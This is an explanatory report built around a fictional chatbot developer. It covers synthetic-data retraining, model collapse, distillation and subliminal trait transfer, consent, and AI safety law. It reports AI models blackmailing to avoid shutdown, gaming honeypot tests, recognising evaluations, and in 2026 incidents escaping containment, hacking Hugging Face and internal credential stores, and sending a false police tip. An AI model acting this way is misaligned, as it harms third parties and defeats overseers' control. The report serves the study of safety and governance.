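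The fictional developer can use a simpler version. As in pretraining, it should decide beforehand who can stop the run and on what grounds, such as a 20-point gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests. It should also save every sampled answer with its prompt, score and checkpoint. At 1,000 tokens each, 800,000 answers take up about 3 gigabytes of text, so the developer can't blame storage costs for not having them if a court later asks for them.

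## Retraining on generated data

The fictional developer can also train on the 800,000 answers it saved during reinforcement learning, articles it asks a model to write, answers it buys from another company's model, and its customers' conversations with the chatbot. Engineers tend to call most of this "synthetic data", but the term covers practices with quite different risks.

| Practice | Source of the text | What the fictional developer might do | Main worry |
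|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | The model's own best answers | Keep the dose calculations that pass a check | Mistakes that slip past the check |
| Generated documents | A model writing to order | Produce articles about a careful pharmacy assistant | The lesson may not carry over to new situations |
| Distillation | Another, usually stronger, model | Buy worked answers from a rival | Unwanted traits and breach of contract |
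| Retraining on conversations | Users and the chatbot together | Train on the pharmacy chain's chat logs | Missing consent |

### Self-training

Most versions of self-training follow the same steps:

1. Collect prompts, or have a model write them.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt.
3. Score the answers with a program, a judge model or a reward model, and discard the weak ones.
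4. Fine-tune the model on the rest, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.
5. Test the new checkpoint on prompts that played no part in training. If it has improved, return to step 2.

Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the answers that won, and nothing pushes it away from those that lost.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method to try to correct a serious fault. In tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The team had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical. A judge model removed every answer that used the unethical option, and the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The rate of misconduct in three tests fell only from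 22 percent to 15 percent, even though every training example showed good behaviour.

The team then instructed the model to think about its ethical position and work openly within the rules while writing its answers, and deleted the instruction before training. The best version cut the rate to about 3 percent, apparently because the answers now included the reasons for the good choice as well as the choice itself. An auditor who read only the training examples would not see the instruction.

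The filter in step 3 works worst on the prompts where the model most needs help. Suppose the fictional developer's checker accepts 95 percent of correct dose calculations and 10 percent of wrong ones. On easy prompts, where the model is right 80 percent of the time, under 3 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. On hard prompts, where it is right 20 percent of the time, 30 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only once in a hundred attempts on the hardest prompts and writes 16 answers to each, 85 percent of those prompts yield no correct answer to keep.

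### Why repeated rounds can ruin a model

Over many rounds, losses like these can add up to model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' output get steadily worse. The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. An engineer draws 100 numbers from it, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next distribution. The next round begins by drawing 100 numbers from this new distribution.

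The usual formula for the variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. Those distances are slightly too small, because the sample's mean lies closer to its own numbers than the true mean does. With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each round:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{100}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\sigma^2_0\approx0.37\,\sigma^2_0$$

After 100 rounds, the variance is down to about 37 percent of its original value. This affects rare values most. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. After 100 rounds, with the mean unchanged, only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that original distance.

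Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the distribution still collapses. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. A few runs with a huge variance keep the average constant while the variance of most runs shrinks. After 100 rounds, half of the runs have less than about 36 percent of the original variance, compared with about 13 percent under the biased formula. This fits the finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

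Text can lose rare facts in the same way. Suppose one leaflet in 10,000 warns of an unusual drug interaction, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If it writes 5,000 new leaflets, there is a 61 percent chance that none contains the warning. In that case, a new model trained only on those leaflets has no way to learn about the interaction.

Shumailov and colleagues usually get the credit for first demonstrating model collapse, though several other groups published related results in 2023, the year their paper first circulated. They fine-tuned a Meta model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured the results by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.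 Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but perplexity rose again over the generations trained on generated text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into each round of training data, the models got only slightly worse.

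### Keeping the original data

The jackrabbit experiment replaced most or all of the old data each time, which developers rarely do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained small language models on simple children's stories to test what happens when developers keep the old data. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose from round to round. When the output was added to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because equally large datasets of purely generated text still made the models worse, though more slowly.

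They also worked out why, for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $e$ be the error that one round adds if new data replaces old. After $n$ rounds the total is $ne$. If data accumulates instead, the new batch in round $i$ is only a fraction $1/i$ of the whole, and the squared error it adds shrinks with the square of that fraction:

$$e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e\approx1.64\,e$$

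After 100 rounds, the error is $100e$ if engineers replace the data each round and about $1.63e$ if they accumulate it. If they instead generate an entirely new and larger dataset each round, the error is about $5.2e$ and keeps growing slowly.

Later work has qualified this good news without overturning it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation can leave so much generated text in the training data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) takes work by the same researchers as evidence that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse.

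The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps rising with every round, while the proof concerns a model that stops improving with more data, so both findings can be true. A developer that keeps its original corpus probably won't end up with a model that produces nonsense, but it may pay to train on 15 trillion tokens and get the benefit of far fewer. The experiments also used small models, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found some exceptions. Their image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated, losing details such as glasses.

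Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest three signs that a supervisor can monitor: common tokens become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and answers about rare subjects deteriorate early. Cautious sampling settings make all three worse because they favour the most likely wording and remove rare cases from the text before it reaches the next training set. The fictional developer could ask every new model the same 500 questions about uncommon medicines.

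### Documents that teach facts

Some developers generate whole documents for the model to learn from. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company Pleias and its academic partners trained models only on a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned smaller models on examples from a leading commercial-scale model, and the smaller models then wrote questions, reasoning and answers based on passages from the articles.

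Their model, with about 600 million parameters, scored 4.7 points below Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open questions, despite training on a small fraction of the tokens. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from so few sources. Model collapse is less of a danger here because the corpus takes its facts directly from human-written articles. The team also varied the questions, because a single large model given rotating instructions kept producing the same few phrasings.

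A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Without these, every question in the corpus would have had a confident answer, and the model would have learned to always give one. If the fictional developer turned medicine leaflets into questions, it would need similar examples. Otherwise, its chatbot might invent doses for drugs the leaflets never mention.

### Documents that teach values

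Documents can also change how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in science fiction. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. So they had a model write new stories in which AIs behaved well, along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

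A set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of honeypots, even though the user faced the temptation rather than the AI. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer using the relevant part of the constitution, and when the team skipped that step, misconduct rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

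*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that such documents can also determine what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their intended rules.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was much less optimistic about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' own results partly support this. Training on the honeypots mostly taught Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pass that kind of test. It almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which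 had the newer training.

The two accounts differ more about how often such training succeeds than about whether it can. Kutasov and colleagues studied mainly smaller and older Claude models and concede that their tests can't rule out other kinds of misconduct. Lindsey describes a wider range of attempts. The fictional developer should therefore test its chatbot in situations quite unlike those in its generated documents. If it writes stories about a careful pharmacy assistant, it could test the chatbot on a request to falsify an insurance claim.

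### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can find in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining replies and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained only lists of numbers.

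Other traits, including misalignment, can pass in the same way, and the data can be computer code or written reasoning. Suppose the fictional developer's current chatbot flatters its users and writes arithmetic exercises for training the next version. The next version might still learn to flatter, even though the exercises contain no flattery.

A simplified version of an argument by Cloud and colleagues shows how this can happen. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let fine-tuning move the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this movement that lies in the teacher's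 direction is proportional to

$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about, so imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the rest of the teacher's behaviour. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but not one that is only told to love cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for both cases, in which the bias shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction and the student learns to reproduce that shift.

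Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile and comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one of their tests, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3 percent with a very large one. The effect vanished when they adjusted all the weights, and it became much weaker when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But they tested only small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's much larger models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

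Other follow-ups are less reassuring. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning on seven new tasks and considers it a general phenomenon. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits still transfer when the data is paraphrased, and even when it contradicts the trait. Early experiments found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between such models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

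Training data can pass a developer's safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The fictional developer should therefore audit the teacher before it generates any data, and test the student for every fault found in the teacher. For sensitive subjects, using a teacher from a different model family would be safer still. That rules out self-training, where the teacher and student always share their weights. None of these steps will catch a fault nobody thought to test for, which is why *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also proposes a method of finding transferred traits without knowing in advance what they are.

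### Who may distil a model

A developer that distils another company's model also faces legal risks. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

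In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An American official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Developers all over the world do train on other models' answers, often with permission, and distillation isn't illegal in itself. The accusation is more serious if a company used false accounts or evaded blocks to collect the answers, because that could support claims of fraud or unauthorised access to computers.

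Otherwise the supplier's clearest claim is breach of contract. It works against a customer who accepted the terms, but probably not against a developer that downloads a dataset somebody else made with the model. The supplier can close the customer's account, but damages are harder to win, because it has to show a loss even though the customer paid for every answer.

The supplier might prefer to sue for copyright infringement, which doesn't depend on a contract. But in the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 when it refused protection for a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author. Most chatbot answers would be unprotected for the same reason. If an answer reproduces a memorised novel, the copyright belongs to the novelist, who could sue the developer for copying the text into a training set.

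The weak copyright claim could even hurt the contract claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed a suit by the social network X, which had used its terms and other state-law claims to try to stop a company from copying and selling public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private version of copyright in material that belonged to its users. A distiller could make a similar argument. The supplier would answer that its model wrote the text at the customer's request, under terms the customer had agreed to, and a court could well accept that.

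Models with downloadable weights may also come with conditions on their output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people use the model's answers to train other models, but anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The fictional developer's lawyers should read the licence of every model used to produce training data, including those that only rewrite or judge text, before the engineers run it.

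### Retraining on users' conversations

Customers' conversations show the developer what people ask and where the chatbot fails. The developer might keep conversations that ended well, have a stronger model rewrite the bad answers, remove names and fine-tune on the result. If it selects conversations that users liked, it risks training the chatbot to flatter users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The developer should use only conversations from customers who have explicitly agreed, as with the prompts it gives annotators. It should record which wording each customer accepted. Before anyone selects training examples, it should exclude conversations from customers who refused, because removing a conversation from a trained model is as difficult as removing pretraining text.

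Consent is harder to obtain properly for children, who often use chatbots without saying how old they are. In the United States, an online service generally needs a parent's consent to collect personal information from a child under 13 if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. In the EU, if a service relies on consent, a parent must give it for any child below the age limit, which each country sets between 13 and 16.

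OpenAI faces several lawsuits over children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from two days in October 2026. One is a proposed class action on behalf of a mother and her two children over the company's acquisition of children's data. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege, among other things, that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. No court has ruled on these claims.

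Regulators can also demand the deletion of models, as in the Everalbum case. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company behind Weight Watchers of collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' consent. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any algorithms it had built with the data. Destroying a model would cost a chatbot developer far more than it cost the diet company. The fictional developer would be wise to leave out any conversation that might be a child's, even if this excludes many adults' conversations as well. It would lose some of its best examples of parents asking about children's medicines, but it could pay annotators to write replacements.

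### Why records weaken with each round

Every round of generated data adds another step between a model and the people whose writing it learned from. In *It's All Training*, a large model and then smaller ones came between Wikipedia's volunteers and the finished corpus. The team can name the article behind a question, but the large model's phrasing and reasoning depended on all of its training data, so a list of the articles documents only part of what went into the corpus.

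Incomplete records make this worse. If the fictional developer can trace 90 percent of each round's documents to the previous round, then after five rounds it can trace only about 59 percent of them back to the beginning. Suppose the woman whose diagnosis appeared in a forum post gets the developer to delete the post. A model that had memorised it may already have written 40 practice conversations about a patient like her. Searching for her name won't find them, and the developer has no record linking them to her post.

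The developer can at least keep the links it creates itself. For every generated document, it should store the exact checkpoint that produced it, the full prompt, any source passage, the filter's version and score, and the licence or consent that applied. The stored prompt must include instructions that engineers later delete, like the one that made Claude's answers more thoughtful. The rejected answers are also worth keeping, because they show what the filter was selecting for.

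These records can't cover web text generated by other people's models. Shumailov and colleagues think it's unclear how anyone could track such text at scale, and suggest that AI companies share information about where content came from. Until they do, a crawl from before chatbots became common is one of the few large collections that a developer can be fairly sure people wrote. So the fictional developer should preserve its oldest crawl and remove text from it only when the law requires.

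## Meeting safety duties before release

The fictional developer's chatbot has no users outside the company yet, but some safety law already applies to it. Until recently, safety before release was mostly a matter of company policy. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun turning such practices into legal requirements. The EU, California and New York are among them. The UK government's view has also shifted. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

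### Counting the computation

All three laws use the amount of training computation to identify the models that need the most attention, because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Pretraining the fictional model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 63 times the threshold of 10²³ at which the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a language model as "general-purpose". It is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, at 63 percent of that figure. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, and the model reaches 6.3 percent of that.

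Later training counts towards each total. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, include pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's law includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but doesn't mention generating data.

For the fictional developer, reinforcement learning barely changes the sum. By the same rule as for pretraining, plus two operations per weight to write each token, its 800,000 answers add about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of one percent. A long run like the one that produced Olmo 3.1 might add a tenth. Generated data could matter much more. If the model writes text and then trains on it once, the developer reaches the EU threshold after

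$$\frac{(10-6.3)\times10^{24}}{(2+6)\times70\times10^{9}}\approx6.6\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

If the developer generates the text with its own larger model, which has 400 billion weights, 3 trillion tokens are enough. Different teams usually run pretraining, data generation and reinforcement learning, so someone has to keep a single running total across all three.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. A small model distilled from a very capable one can be more dangerous than other models trained with the same amount of computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it doesn't pose one.

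### The EU duties in order

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when its main pretraining run starts. By then the fictional developer should be writing the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for any general-purpose model. This documentation covers design choices, training methods, computation and test results. The developer must also prepare the copyright policy, the training summary, and information for companies that will build on the model.

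The heavier duties would apply to its successor if, for example, the developer planned a model with 140 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens, which would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or of knowing that it will. Because the developer can calculate the total from its plan, the two weeks probably begin when management approves the run, months before training reaches the threshold.

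A developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The successor's developer would go through these steps:

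1. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, adopt a framework that states how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. Choose points for lighter tests during development, such as a certain amount of computation, the start of reinforcement learning, or the day the model gets access to new tools.
3. Assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.
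4. Continue only if the results fall within the accepted levels, and otherwise add safeguards or stop.
5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

The Code requires a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm.

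Companies can read "lifecycle" narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets the Code and California's law, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It covers models deployed internally only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. A model that never leaves the research department could easily fall outside the process.

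Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model's sale or order its recall. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

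California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, so the law applies before the model is finished. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover models used only by the company's own staff, including the chance that such a model evades oversight. About every three months, the developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. When it releases a model, it must publish a report on the risks it assessed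 and how much outside evaluators were involved.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to largely match California's law, and the rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in setting a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher penalty for repeat violations.

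| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Fictional developer, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below, but basic duties apply | Far below | Far below |
| Successor, at 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below | Below |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
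| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of €600 million. It would have to violate California's SB 53 hundreds of times to owe as much. For companies of that size, the published framework may matter more than the fines, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it.

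### The escapes and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced for the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to target it.

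One of OpenAI's internal services failed on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The model mainly involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, as Boone recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published a longer report on 26 August, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises in Japanese. METR and Redwood Research investigated separately.

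Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face or from its own alert. This matters legally because reporting deadlines run from discovery. The announcement came 16 days after OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July. That is just outside California's limit if discovery means 5 July, but the announcement may have been prompt if discovery means the day OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI may also have told regulators something privately before the announcement.

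It's doubtful that SB 53 required a report. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. However, there is an exception for tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test, and the state could reply that the test was designed to elicit cyberattacks, not an escape.

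After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the July incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company means to release it. The policy therefore applied to Astra when the laws on release did not.

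OpenAI also admits in the August post that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run in which models used tools. The wider monitoring it has since introduced uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

On 20 September an agent in training reached the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had set a rule that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. If the September alert was in that class, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable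 models until 1 October.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

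### The lawsuits in California

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bonta's two claims. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. Neither claim depends on a computation threshold, a death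 or $1 billion in damage, so the state can avoid most of the difficulties with SB 53.

The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. Some agents reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and alleges that it sent mostly public information and redacted documents.

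Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports Bonta's view that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The earlier incidents matter most here, because a company that has already lost control of its agents dozens of times will struggle to call the next time a surprise, while a single escape might be bad luck. It is therefore important for the court to establish how many of the 80 incidents happened before July.

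OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it is a weak defence to either claim and, if anything, supports the argument that the risk was well known.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. California courts have held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and made them pay to remove it. Those companies had sold their product to the public, whereas OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, so Bonta will have to show that the testing itself endangered the community. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. He can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time, and its internal test results and sign-offs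 would be obvious evidence.

Four days before Bonta, on 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the year's incidents and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. It contends that the defendants have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped".

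Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs are private parties, who since 2004 have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and money to deal with the conduct, but the groups will have to show that they did so for each defendant. They also need to ask for an order that a judge can supervise, such as one to monitor every training run. An order not to build dangerous AI would leave the judge to decide what counts as dangerous.

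### Whether EU law exempts testing

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such testing.

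Their argument starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model from the Act until its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Legislators wanted companies and universities to be able to experiment without a compliance department. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. If OpenAI never meant to sell the model that broke into Hugging Face, it arguably was never the model's provider and did not have to give the Commission a risk assessment or incident report for it.

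One reply is that the last sentence of the same paragraph denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents' actions affected real companies and websites. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

A better reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as its sale or use. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The two provisions are consistent if the exemption protects models that never reach the market, while a developer that releases a model has to account for how it was built. On this reading, the Commission could examine how Astra was trained but would have trouble doing the same for a model that stayed in the research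 department.

The Article 2(8) exemption is weakest for the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic was not testing Haiku 4.5 before it reached the market. The model had been on sale for months by July 2026. Exempt research must also comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection rules, so a company whose agents read another firm's employee records could not use the exemption as a defence.

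If the Commission loses this argument, the EU would have authority over finished models but much less over the most capable ones, which companies may keep for internal use. California's law explicitly covers internal use, though its training-compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

### Safety cases and approval at each stage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration because new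 behaviour can appear at each level of capability.

The fictional developer could begin with the claim that reinforcement learning on this checkpoint won't harm anyone outside the company. It would then break this into three checkable parts: the model rarely tries to get around restrictions; if it tries, it can't reach anything outside; and if it does reach something, staff will notice and stop it in time. Each part needs evidence, a list of assumptions and a named owner.

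Tests of the model's behaviour can't support the whole claim. As in the audit of the annotators' comparisons, 300 clean results would show only that the model probably tries to evade a restriction in fewer than 1 percent of its answers. At a rate of 1 percent, it would make 8,000 attempts in 800,000 training answers. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 800,000, the developer would need about 2.4 million clean tests. Even those would be weaker evidence if the model could recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. The case for training therefore has to depend mainly on isolation and monitoring.

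OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. When staff start using a model for real work, it can access the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour. After release, OpenAI also investigates misuse across many accounts.

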